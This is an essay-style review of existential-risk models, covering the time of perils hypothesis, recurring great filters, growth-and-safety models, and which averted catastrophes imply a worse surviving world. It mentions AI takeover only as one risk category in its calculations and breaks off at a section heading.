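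So we need to know how likely the danger is to pass, given that humanity is in danger now. In a discussion of Thorstad's 2023 paper on three mistakes, one participant supposed a 10% chance that extinction risk drops permanently to zero if we get through the current period, and a 90% chance that it stays very high. The participant estimated that this makes preventing extinction about a tenth as cost-effective. The formula gives nearly the same result, since the saved-world mean at a q of 10% is about 1,000v instead of 10,000v. The participant's 10% already applies to a world in danger, so it isn't inflated by counting worlds that were always safe.

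Using q in this way assumes that the two kinds of vulnerable world are equally dangerous now. If they aren't, we need to use the share of rescues that happen in temporarily vulnerable worlds instead of q. Suppose the first forecaster puts this century's risk at 30% in permanently vulnerable worlds and 10% in temporarily vulnerable ones. Then fewer than 6% of rescues save a temporarily vulnerable world, and the saved-world mean falls from about 1,430v to 530v.

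Even a small chance q that the danger is temporary greatly raises the mean value of the saved world. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, a q of one in 2,000 doubles the mean from 5v to 10v. A q of 1%, which means being 99% sure that high risk is permanent, raises it to about 105v. If the later risk is one in a million per century, as Shulman suggested, a q of 1% raises it to about 10,000v.

Thorstad accepted a version of this point in the forum discussion, agreeing that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives prevention astronomical value on many assumptions. A low later risk is not enough by itself to produce that value. Suppose vulnerable worlds have a one-in-a-million chance of becoming as safe as Shulman suggests. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk then gains 0.1v from the permanently vulnerable worlds and only 0.02v from the temporarily vulnerable ones. If a safe century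 is also worth a billion times as much as ours, the gain from the temporarily vulnerable worlds rises to 20 million v.

Thorstad replied that if the perils have only a small chance of ending, prevention still loses much of its supposed advantage. Suppose preventing extinction would be 10¹⁵ times as valuable as the best alternative if the perils end. A one in 100,000 chance of that reduces the advantage to 10¹⁰. Doubts about moral theory, or about whether the future will be good, might reduce it further, and Thorstad suggested that several such doubts together might eliminate it. Given the three types of world, the probability to use here is the chance that a dangerous world becomes safe. If that chance is one in 100,000, the advantage falls by the full factor of 100,000. Using the overall chance of a safe future instead would reduce the advantage far too little if most of that chance came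 from worlds that were always safe.

### If the perils come back

Thorstad also pointed out that the form of the time of perils hypothesis matters, because a world can survive one dangerous period without becoming permanently safe. Risk might fall by a factor of ten thousand but still rise every so often to today's level or higher.

Muñoz Morán models this possibility with "great filters", periods of unusually high extinction risk separated by periods of low risk. The time of perils is the version with one filter. In the example with two, humanity faces a dangerous century, five low-risk centuries, another dangerous century, and then a long low-risk era. He mentions the death of the sun and a meeting with hostile aliens as possible later filters.

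In one illustration, calculated year by year, the risk totals 20% over the first hundred years and is 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years adds about 28.6 years to humanity's expected future, compared with about 2.5 years if the higher risk were permanent.

Halving the risk is too much to expect, so the main results are for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of it. (Muñoz Morán calls this one basis point, although that term normally means a hundredth of a percentage point, not a fraction of the existing risk.) The next table shows the value of such an action if its effect lasts five years, measured in years of the world's present value. The columns differ in how value is assumed to grow over time.

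| Risk profile | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.000498 | 0.00274 | 0.0250 | 0.337 |
| Time of perils | 0.00887 | 0.911 | 182 | 54,600 |
| Two filters | 0.00728 | 0.737 | 147 | 44,100 |
| Decaying risk | 0.000522 | 0.00312 | 0.0332 | 0.558 |

Without growth, the action is worth a little over four hours of the world's existence under constant risk and about three days under a time of perils. The value increases only by a factor of 18 because the model's safe era still has an annual risk of 0.01%, or about 1% per century. Thorstad's formula gives a similar factor of 20 for a single perilous century followed by a 1% risk per century.

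Growth makes the time of perils matter far more. With cubic growth, the action is worth about 160,000 times as much under a time of perils as under constant risk, because many more worlds last long enough to benefit from the growth. Muñoz Morán writes that under a time of perils, cubic growth makes the action 11 million times as valuable as no growth does, but the figures in the table give about six million.

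He also writes that a second filter reduces the value of the action by about 25%. His figures show a smaller loss. It is 18% without growth and 19% with it if the action's effect lasts five years, and it stays between 17% and 20% for every effect he considers that lasts from one year to 500. The 25% may come from making the comparison the other way round, since the time of perils is worth between 22% and 24% more than two filters in the table. A loss of nearly a fifth is what we would expect if the second filter destroyed about a fifth of the worlds that reached it. (An effect lasting 2,000 years is worth more with two filters than with one, because it also reduces the danger in the second.)

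One more filter therefore makes little difference, but an endless series of them greatly shortens the saved world's expected future. If a 20% risk returns once every hundred centuries and the risk in each of the others is 0.01%, a world saved this century can expect about 480 centuries, compared with 10,000 if the perils never return. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 10v instead of 200v. If the dangerous century comes once in every ten, the saved world can expect only about 50 centuries and the intervention is worth about 1v. The saved world's expected future is roughly the time between dangerous periods divided by the risk in each, as long as the risk in the quiet centuries is small enough to ignore.

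The result is much better if each period of danger is milder than the last. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first dangerous period and halves in each one after that. A world that gets through the first has an 81% chance of surviving all the others, even though there are infinitely many.

### What a rescue implies about the next filter

Muñoz Morán's model treats the risk in each filter as known. If we are unsure how well humanity copes with dangerous periods, the saved worlds have less value than the model implies.

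Suppose half of all worlds are careful and face a 5% risk in each filter, while the other half are careless and face 35%. The average is 20%. Under proportional reduction, seven out of eight worlds saved in the first filter are careless. The average risk in the second filter is 31% for the saved worlds and 17% for those that survived unaided.

The difference grows with the number of filters. If ten more lie ahead, a world that survived the first unaided has a 36% chance of surviving them all. A saved world has a 9% chance, mostly because one saved world in eight is careful. Using the known 20% risk for every filter would give 11% for both.

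### When risk declines gradually

Risk might also fall smoothly instead of dropping at a particular date. In Muñoz Morán's version of this, the risk at time t is

r(t) = r₀e^(−λt) + r∞

Here λ is the speed of the decline and r∞ is the level the risk eventually approaches. With his default settings, the decline makes the action worth only about 5% more than under constant risk if value doesn't grow, and less than twice as much even with cubic growth.

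A falling risk can help very little if it falls slowly. Suppose the risk starts at a rate of 20% per century and falls towards zero. If the rate halves every century, humanity has a 72% chance of surviving forever. That chance drops to 20% if the rate takes five centuries to halve, 4% if it takes ten, and about one in ten million if it takes fifty. A slow decline therefore has the same effect as a long time of perils, because nearly every saved world perishes before it becomes safe.

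## How likely is high risk now to be followed by low risk later?

Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020, with most of the risk coming from technology. He gave one in ten to artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with ours, and his figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8.6%. He put climate change at one in a thousand and all natural hazards together at one in ten thousand.

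Other people's estimates vary widely. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, while Vasco Grilo guesses that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is about one in ten million. That rate amounts to one in a million per century, the risk Shulman expects in a safe state. Someone who agrees with Grilo would therefore think humanity is already safe, and wouldn't need to assume a time of perils.

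People who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. *High risk, low reward* points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful than ours, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. To get from one in six per century to 0.01%, the risk has to fall by a factor of about 1,700, and it has to do so before most of the saved worlds perish.

### Is lasting danger more likely than passing danger?

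Thorstad argued in the comments under his forum post that the time of perils hypothesis is strange, because few quantities in nature stay moderate for a long time, rise suddenly, and then fall almost to zero forever. He thought that most people, before hearing any arguments for the hypothesis, would give it a probability of less than one in a million, or even one in a billion.

One participant replied that most of the strangeness comes from the claim that risk is high now. Humanity's long record shows that risk was low for most of history, so anyone who thinks it is high today already accepts one large, sudden change. Whether risk then stays high or falls again is an open question. Without arguments for lasting danger, the participant would give the time of perils hypothesis a probability of at least 10%.

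The participant supported this with examples from individual lives. Someone who catches a dangerous infection or gets shot at usually dies or returns to roughly normal risk. Hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death in one period after another. The participant admitted that the same examples count against expecting extreme safety afterwards, since a patient who recovers doesn't become much safer than before. But humanity may not need extreme safety to have a long future. If its risk merely returned to Ord's figure for natural hazards, a saved world could expect to last 10,000 centuries.

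Another participant listed other ways risk might vary. It might swing regularly between high and low, in which case the long quiet past suggests that the swings are slow and the dangerous period will be long. It might drift at random. Or large changes might be rare, in which case we should expect risk to stay near its new level after one occurs. This participant also noted that Thorstad doubted that risk would fall quickly to a very low level, which is only one version of the claim that risk will fall. The first participant conceded having overlooked oscillation, and said that such considerations might justify being between 90% and 99.9% sure that there is no time of perils.

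In the example with three types of world, if the chance that the danger passes were 0.1% instead of 10%, the saved-world mean would fall from about 1,000v to 15v.

The disagreement depends on whether a fall in risk is permanent, as a simple model shows. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, and that at the end of each century there is a 1% chance of a change that lowers it to 0.01%. If the change is permanent, a world saved this century has about a 5% chance of reaching safety before it perishes, and its expected future is about 486 centuries. If a safe world also has a 1% chance per century of becoming dangerous again, the expected future falls to about ten centuries. It is still about ten if the chance of a change is 10% in both directions, because equal chances leave the world in danger half the time, however often it switches.

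So averting a catastrophe can be valuable even if risk levels rarely change, but only if a shift from low risk to high is much less likely than a shift from high to low. We can't tell whether it is from the lists of possible patterns. One in a million still seems too low a starting probability for lasting safety after high risk, because it requires near certainty that dangerous worlds never become safe for long.

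The first participant also asked whether someone who woke from a frozen sleep in the 41st century would expect it to be as dangerous as the 21st. They probably would not, but the second participant pointed out that survivor selection would explain this even if no world had become safer. The thought experiment therefore mainly supports low risk in worlds that were safe all along.

### Growing wisdom

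Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise. He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering dangerous technology, with some limiting its use and surviving while others perished. Derek Parfit thought that humanity would get through its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord treats humanity as a single agent still in its infancy, and hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity as it grows up.

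*High risk, low reward* objects that nobody has explained why these virtues should grow quickly, or how they would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. If unity led a government that represents a twentieth of the world's people to care about all of them, that government would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

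Thorstad's factor of twenty limits how much more a government cares about the risk, but the risk itself could fall by a larger factor. If risk is inversely proportional to spending, twenty times the spending cuts it from 20% to 1%. If it is inversely proportional to the 2.5th power of spending, it falls to about 0.01%. Unity could also remove some dangers directly, such as nuclear war between the countries that merged.

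A commenter on Thorstad's post thought large reductions in risk were ordinary, because engineers routinely achieve them when they build aircraft and computers. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody could study an extinction afterwards.

The argument from wisdom is also weaker for worlds that are dangerous now. Wise worlds are probably less dangerous to begin with, and MacAskill expected a rescued society to have poor prospects because it probably coordinates badly. If wisdom grows mainly in places that already have some, it mainly makes safe worlds safer. It helps dangerous worlds only if people become more careful because of the danger, as they might after a narrow escape.

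### Richer societies buy more safety

Countries often pollute heavily while getting rich and then pay to clean up, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists call this rise and fall in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Growth* applies the idea to existential risk.

In his model, some people produce consumption goods, C, and others produce safety, H. Technology raises the output of both groups. The risk at any moment is

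δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. Suppose both exponents are 1 and only 1% of workers produce safety. If society moves to an even split, consumption falls by about half and the output of safety rises fiftyfold, so the risk falls by a factor of about 99. A risk of 20% per century becomes about 0.2%. Society can't repeat this step, so any further large reduction has to come mainly from better safety technology.

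Aschenbrenner proves that a society that allocates its resources optimally will drive the risk exponentially towards zero if the marginal value of consumption falls quickly enough and consumption doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it. If the risk grows too steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too fast, a catastrophe will eventually happen whatever society does. Thorstad remarked in the forum discussion that the model only shows what follows if safety research works quickly enough, not that it does.

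*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions two trends that fit the theory. Health care has taken a rising share of spending, and research on alternative energy has grown sharply. Both are weak evidence about extinction, because people buy health care mostly to protect themselves and their families from familiar dangers.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but *High risk, low reward* raises several objections to it. People who estimate high risks worry about technologies such as engineered viruses, and reducing consumption would do little about those. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, which is why Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea.

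Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later paper with the same title, made technology itself the source of the danger. They believe their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. If A is the level of technology, it is also the most that people could consume. Policy allows them a fraction x of this, so consumption is C = Ax, and the risk is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

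New technology now raises the risk unless policy becomes stricter. We can see what the model requires by replacing x with C/A:

δ = δ̄ × C^β ÷ A^(β − α)

Assuming β is larger than α, better technology makes people safer if their consumption stays the same. Much of the disagreement between Thorstad and his critics is about this assumption. If α were larger than β, risk would keep rising even if consumption never grew.

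The risk falls only if consumption grows more slowly than (1 − α/β) times the growth rate of technology. For example, if α is 1, β is 2 and technology grows by 2% a year, consumption has to grow by less than 1% a year. The next table starts from a risk of 20% per century and ignores natural hazards.

| Growth in consumption per year | Time for the risk to halve | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
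| 0% | 35 years | 89% |
| 0.5% | 69 years | 80% |
| 0.9% | 350 years | 33% |
| 0.99% | 3,500 years | 1 in 70,000 |

Risk falls in every row, but in the last row it again falls too slowly to help, so a theorem that risk eventually approaches zero does not show that it falls fast enough. In the model, people will accept slow consumption growth if they are rich enough that more consumption hardly matters to them.

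Real societies may not choose as well as the model's planner. Safety is a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh likewise argued that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because future generations get much of the benefit.

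Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow their planner to discount the future at any rate, so impatience alone doesn't defeat the argument. Free-riding may also only delay the fall in risk in this model. A government that counts only a twentieth of the world's benefit from safety would tolerate up to about twenty times as much risk at the same level of wealth. If the risk halves every 69 years, it reaches any given level about 300 years late. Three more centuries at 20% risk per century would destroy about half of the worlds that entered them.

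Faster growth might bring low risk sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if each level of technology carries its own risk, moving through the levels faster reduces the total risk, provided the danger was going to pass anyway. If it wasn't, catastrophe is certain whether growth is fast or slow. Speed may not help if the danger comes from inventing things, because a faster society runs the same dangerous experiments sooner. In their December 2025 abstract, they conclude more definitely that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

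This argument supports expecting low risk later in worlds that are dangerous now, because the same growth first creates the danger and then provides the money to deal with it. But α and β may differ between worlds. Where technology is more dangerous or safety is harder to buy, risk is likely to be higher today and to fall more slowly. Worlds in the bottom rows of the table will therefore probably need rescuing more often than those in the top rows.

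### Settlement beyond Earth

If humanity lived on many planets, a disaster on one of them would not wipe it out. Sagan and Elon Musk have given this as a reason to settle space. Settlement would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but on Ord's figures, natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of the total risk.

Space settlement could also protect against climate change and perhaps nuclear war. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that it would soon offer much protection against engineered pandemics or hostile AI, since anyone able to kill everybody on Earth could probably reach Mars. A commenter replied that a Martian colony would be full of airlocks and might get some warning. Thorstad accepts that settlements light years apart would be much safer, but thinks we are many millennia from building them.

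If each of six settlements had an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all six in the same century would be about 0.006%. But if a tenth of each settlement's risk came from something that would destroy them all at once, the chance of losing every settlement would be at least 2%, however many there were. Settlement can therefore protect a world that is in danger now if most of its dangers are local, but the dangers that Ord considers largest probably aren't local.

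### Advanced AI and stable states

Shulman's forum comment gave seven reasons for expecting civilisation to reach a safe state. He uses "aligned" AI to mean AI with the goals its makers want it to have.

| Development | What it would protect against |
|---|---|
| Greater wealth and better technology | Natural disasters |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Natural and engineered diseases |
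| Advanced technology in neutral countries | Nuclear winter |
| Cheap local production | Broken supply chains |
| Space settlement | Local disasters |
| Aligned AI | Misaligned AI and many other threats |
| Stable policies, such as treaties that AI police enforce | War with weapons of mass destruction |

Most of these developments would reduce a known danger. Thorstad worries that others will follow, because people will invent new destructive technologies and reckless leaders will come to power again. Aligned AI and stable policies could answer this worry, since they might protect against threats that nobody has thought of yet. Shulman also expects the world to fluctuate until it settles into some stable situation. Whether the change lasts matters greatly in the small model above, where a permanent change gives a saved world 486 centuries and a reversible one gives it ten.

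Thorstad left AI out of both the forum post and the paper because the questions it raises would take too long to settle. He did not claim to have refuted this route to safety, and he concluded that if the other routes fail, it becomes even more important to find out whether this one works.

One commenter thought that danger from AI would probably come only once, because if the first superhuman AI doesn't destroy humanity, later ones will face an opponent with a head start. But even if the AI danger disappeared, a saved world could expect to last only about twelve centuries if Ord's 8.6% risk from pandemics and other man-made threats remained in every later century. For the expected future to be much longer, AI would have to reduce those dangers as well.

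Another commenter suggested that bad actors might keep creating misaligned AI, and that this alone could pose a risk of 1% to 5% per century. At that rate, a saved world would last 20 to 100 centuries on average. Shulman answered that a rogue AI can grow explosively today only because so many resources are unused. Once trillions of aligned AIs are using them, a newcomer would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantage. Countries could also jointly build and inspect the AI systems that enforce treaties between them.

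MacAskill's Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how such an arrangement might last. A dominant power, or several countries together, would write a constitution and train an AI to understand and enforce it. They would give the AI control over police and military systems and store copies of it in many places. As the working AIs learned and changed, the original copy could check that they still had the same goals.

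He also thinks that the causes of upheaval might disappear. New inventions have often overturned the existing order, but this would stop once people had discovered nearly everything. Conquest would stop if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between distant stars. And a government could extend its hold step by step, using ten secure years to arrange the next twenty, those twenty to arrange the next forty, and so on. If each period had a 10% chance of failure, the arrangement would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, which is more than 10,000 years.

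MacAskill expects that if AI speeds up research, humanity will pass through many dangerous technologies in years or decades. The period of high risk would then be short, which matters as much as whether it ends. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of artificial general intelligence at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. But he doesn't think everything is about to be settled, since he estimates that events this century will remove only about a third of the variance in the value of the future.

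Advanced AI could also prolong the period of high risk. A forum writer to whom Shulman was replying pointed out that AI might be aligned at first and become misaligned later, so people would have to guard against this indefinitely, as they do with nuclear weapons. The writer also expected new threats to keep appearing and dangerous tools to keep getting cheaper. Another commenter doubted that AIs in distant colonies, perhaps with different values, could stay coordinated for millions of years.

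Stability can also be bad. Forethought warns that the same methods would let a dictator rule forever over people designed to approve of the regime. Such a regime might have no risk of extinction, but it would itself be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed nearly all the value of the future. The AI route therefore requires a stable state that is also worth living in.

This argument, unlike the argument from wisdom, links present danger to later safety. A commenter on Thorstad's post observed that an AI powerful enough to kill people on other planets would also be powerful enough to protect them if it were aligned. The worlds in most danger from AI may therefore also have the best means of ending the other dangers, if they survive.

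Shulman puts the overall chance of reaching a safe state above 50%, but the chance for dangerous worlds depends on how many worlds were always safe. Suppose the overall chance is exactly 50%, 30% of worlds were always safe, and the rest face a 20% risk this century. Then the dangerous worlds that survive the century must have about a 36% chance of becoming safe. If half of all worlds were always safe instead, that chance would have to be zero.

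### The case for permanent vulnerability

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, but nobody knew that beforehand. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

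Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

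A period of vulnerability ends only if someone finds an affordable defence or people lose the ability to use the weapon. Better defences can't solve the problem if attackers keep their advantage even when technology is fully developed. That possibility is the main reason to doubt that β is larger than α in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

Bostrom's argument also weakens the case that growing wisdom will lower the risk. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know even to within an order of magnitude how many such people it would take. If the number needed could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the number of willing people would make a difference in only about 5% of cases. With three orders of magnitude, it would make a difference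 in about 10%.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies less about extinction than it may seem to. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A world could suffer such disasters repeatedly and still have a low existential risk. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

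He also describes a way out, which would require states that can stop almost any individual from preparing a mass killing, and global institutions that can make states cooperate. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, while AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks, which he thinks are already well known, but he does not suggest that they are small.

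A dangerous world that could discover a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, needs a lasting system of enforcement much like the one Shulman and MacAskill describe. Bostrom gives a reason to think that dangerous worlds will stay dangerous without such a system, but his hypothesis doesn't settle whether they will get one.

A rough estimate can start from the 90% forecast for artificial general intelligence by 2100. If there is then a one-in-three chance that it leads to a lasting system able to keep the risk at 0.01% per century, and a one-in-two chance that life under this system is good, the chance that the danger passes permanently this century is 15%, and the saved-world mean is about 1,500v. If the last two steps each have only a one-in-ten chance, the results are 0.9% and about 95v. Both means are far above the 5v of a world whose risk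 never falls.

These probabilities must be conditional on the world being in danger now. AI is the largest danger on Ord's list, so learning that our world is dangerous should make us more confident that powerful AI is coming. It should also make us less confident that people will build it carefully or agree on how to use it, which are the less certain steps in the estimate.

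## Which averted catastrophes are bad news about the world that survives?

Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* contrasts asteroids with nuclear war. The psychologist Steven Pinker may be right that violence will keep declining until people live at peace for good, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep breaking out in wars. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so deflecting asteroids saves both kinds equally often. Preventing nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds, because such a war is more likely to start there.

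Trammell added that someone who thought a violent future would be worse than none might even oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an organisation that works to prevent nuclear war, because a war could prevent that future. If the violent future is just shorter, not worse than none, preventing a war is still worthwhile, though less so than preventing an equally likely asteroid impact.

A commenter pointed out that Pinker credits the decline in violence to trade, social norms and women's growing power, not to a peaceful human nature. Trammell explained that the two hypotheses were about how low violence can go. Under one it can fall to nothing, and under the other people can never get it below, say, one world war per century.

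Suppose the two kinds of world are equally likely. In the violent world, war carries a 10% risk of extinction every century, so a saved world lasts ten centuries on average. In the peaceful world, the risk of extinction through war is 2% this century, and the total risk is 0.01% in each later century, so a saved world lasts 10,000 centuries on average. If we remove the same small asteroid risk from both worlds, the saved-world mean is 5,005v. If we instead remove a tenth of the war risk from both, the mean is 1,675v, because five of every six rescues happen in the violent world. Averting extinction through war is therefore worth about a third as much as averting extinction by an asteroid.

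Even an averted asteroid impact may be slightly bad news about the world that survives. If the world needed our help, nobody else had dealt with the asteroid, which suggests that people neglect the dangers they face. But we learn little from the rescue about when the next large asteroid will arrive, because we already know from humanity's long record that such impacts are rare.

### Accidents and attacks

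Another commenter objected that much of the risk of nuclear war comes from accidents, which don't show that people are violent. Trammell replied that the NTI would still disproportionately save violent worlds as long as it worked at all to prevent intentional catastrophes. But he agreed that much of its work should also prevent accidents, and that the NTI might not differ much from asteroid deflection.

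The difference depends on the mix of accidents and deliberate attacks. Suppose accidents account for two percentage points of this century's risk in both worlds, and attacks for the other eight in the violent one.

| What the intervention prevents | Share of rescues in the violent world | Saved-world mean |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 50% | 5,005v |
| Accidental nuclear war | 50% | 5,005v |
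| Both kinds of nuclear war | 83% | 1,675v |
| Deliberate nuclear war | 100% | 10v |

Here, averting an accidental war is worth 500 times as much as averting a deliberate one. The real gap is probably much smaller, because accidents are unlikely to be equally common in both worlds. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons. Five involved an escalating conflict. Four others began with, respectively, a training tape, a faulty computer chip, a technical error and a research rocket that looked like a missile. A faulty chip is dangerous only where hostile states have missiles ready to launch in response to a false alarm. Violent worlds should therefore have more accidental wars too.

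Accidents can also reveal bad incentives. A commenter summarising Pinker's views suggested that if very few people want to cause as much harm as possible, we should worry more about people who mean no harm but act under the pressure of profit or patriotism. These pressures may last as long as violent impulses do.

### If people can change

One reader thought Trammell's example assumed a fixed human nature. How people behave depends heavily on their situation and culture, and differs from person to person. So if somebody was about to start a nuclear war, that is evidence about how people behave now, not how they will behave in a thousand years. The reader thought that within a decade we might find very successful ways to temper violent inclinations, and that changes to our biology could eventually do far more.

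The reader also worried about what Trammell's reasoning might justify. We wouldn't let a child keep a gun on the grounds that, if something went wrong, it would show the child had always been reckless.

This objection is strong if the change is likely. Suppose people in the violent world will certainly become peaceful after five dangerous centuries, counting this one, and will then be as safe as those in the peaceful world. The expected future of a saved violent world is then about 6,560 centuries instead of ten, and averting a war is worth 86% as much as averting an asteroid impact. If there is only a 10% chance that these people ever become peaceful, averting a war is worth 42% as much.

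There is some reason to doubt that leaders will change much. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* describes overconfidence and several other biases as ubiquitous. It adds that many new nuclear powers have authoritarian leaders, whom institutions and public opinion do little to restrain. But institutions are easier to change than biases, and a country can become safer by giving an overconfident leader less power.

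Trammell agreed that the objection was a good argument against relying much on the psychological example, and that preventing a nuclear war soon might not be such a bad sign for what follows. But he said the example was only an illustration, and that the value of averting a catastrophe might instead depend on what we believe about technological development, or on many other things. The reader replied that most of these depend on psychology, because the laws of physics limit what people can invent but don't determine whether they use it well.

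Technology matters more than that reply implies. In Bostrom's imagined world of easily made nuclear weapons, people might be no more violent than we are. If one person in a hundred million wanted to use such a weapon, a population of eight billion would contain 80 such people. Halving that number twice would still leave 20, so changing human psychology would make that world safe only if the change reached almost everybody.

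### Engineered pandemics

In the bioterrorism example from the comments on Trammell's essay, an averted attack implies that someone was willing and able to kill everyone. Pinker has argued that very few people are willing. One person could cause a $100 million drug recall with poison in one pharmacy, or kill dozens with a car, yet such attacks are rare. A commenter replied that this record is a poor guide to the future, because technology keeps reducing the skill needed to cause mass disruption.

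Pinker could also be right about the average world but wrong about the worlds that would otherwise suffer a catastrophe. Suppose we are 90% sure that would-be mass murderers are rare and the risk of a catastrophic attack this century is 0.1%. In the remaining 10% of cases, they are common and the risk is 10%. If we reduce the risk by the same proportion in both cases, about 92% of the catastrophes we avert are in worlds where would-be mass murderers are common.

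If an engineered virus could have killed everyone, other people can probably make a similar one even after the attackers are arrested, until somebody develops a defence. A laboratory leak is evidence of carelessness rather than malice, and stricter rules could prevent another, but it also shows that such a virus is possible. Averted pandemics are therefore bad news partly because of facts about biology, which would stay the same even if people became kinder.

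General defences are an exception. A system that detects and blocks any new pathogen would also protect against later attackers, so the saved world would be safer than the averted attack suggests.

### What the catastrophe leaves behind

A refuge, such as Trammell's bunkers full of canned beans, probably saves people in a dangerous type of world, and only after the catastrophe has wrecked it. In the example above, a refuge that works equally well against both kinds of nuclear war saves worlds whose expected future would have averaged 1,675 centuries without the war. If the survivors have only an even chance of rebuilding civilisation, and their future is worth little if they fail, that average falls to about 840 centuries.

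*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal 2019) argues that we should expect a global catastrophe to lower the value of the long-term future even if humanity survives it. This favours work on the sources of extinction risk, because that work also prevents smaller disasters, whereas a refuge doesn't prevent disasters of any size. The extra benefit of preventing these smaller disasters could be large if most global catastrophes would stop short of extinction.

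One commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* recalled an idea from the risk researcher Seth Baum that, if recovery is fairly quick, it may be better for a violent civilisation to destroy itself early, before it has the technology to cause extinction. The survivors would then get another chance. Whether they would use it better depends on where the violence came from, since they might build new institutions but would still have the same biology.

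MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans alone died out, another species would more likely than not eventually develop a civilisation. Preventing a pandemic that kills only humans may therefore gain less than we would estimate if we assigned extinction a value of zero. This applies less to preventing an AI takeover, since a hostile AI might leave no room for a successor on Earth. The possibility of a successor affects how much worse things would have gone without our efforts, but not which worlds we save.

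### When a rescue is good news

The correlation may be positive for AI. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of computation. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible software could get from a given amount of it. If software could get a great deal, AI will probably become dangerously capable sooner after it starts to improve, which raises the risk of a takeover. But humanity could also produce more value with the same computation, so the best attainable future is larger. A world that narrowly escapes an AI takeover is therefore more likely to have an enormous amount to gain.

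For example, suppose high and low efficiency are equally likely. With high efficiency, the risk of takeover is 30% and the surviving future is worth ten units. With low efficiency, the risk is 10% and the future is worth two units. The prior mean is six units. Under proportional reduction, three-quarters of rescues happen in the high-efficiency world, so the mean value of a saved world is eight units. The usual method would understate the value of a rescue here.

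This works only if we measure every future on the same scale. MacAskill and Trammell normally express value as a share of the value of the best feasible future, but discovering that computers can do more would raise that maximum as well. The future could then become much larger while its share stayed the same. They avoid this problem by fixing the maximum at the level we expected before the discovery.

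They still think the negative correlation, in which high risk goes with a badly run world, is the stronger of the two. Their main reason is that they aren't sure how closely efficiency is tied to either the risk of takeover or the value of the future. They acknowledge that this is debatable.

There is also an arithmetical reason to expect the negative correlation to matter more. Under proportional reduction, the ratio of the saved-world mean to the prior mean cannot exceed the highest risk of any world type divided by the average risk. No risk can exceed 100%, so if the average is 20%, a positive correlation can multiply the value of a rescue by at most five. In the efficiency example the limit is only 1.5, however large the better future is. A negative correlation can divide the value by thousands, because the risk in the safest worlds may be close to zero.

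Both correlations could hold at once. Suppose that well-run and badly run worlds are equally likely to have high efficiency, and that high efficiency multiplies the risk by 1.5 while low efficiency halves it. If efficiency also changes the value of the future in the same proportions as before, the mean value of the future in saved worlds rises from about a fifth of the prior mean to about a quarter. With these invented numbers, efficiency offsets little of the bad news about how people run the world.

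Gloor suggested that AI safety research has the most impact where some people would have built a dangerous AI without the researchers' help. Those people would still be around after the catastrophe was averted. But if humanity keeps control of powerful AI, it might also use that AI to end the other dangers. Another commenter guessed that careful analysis along Trammell's lines would shift our emphasis from nuclear war toward AI. That seems plausible, since nuclear weapons offer no comparable chance of lasting safety.

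### Do people learn from near misses?

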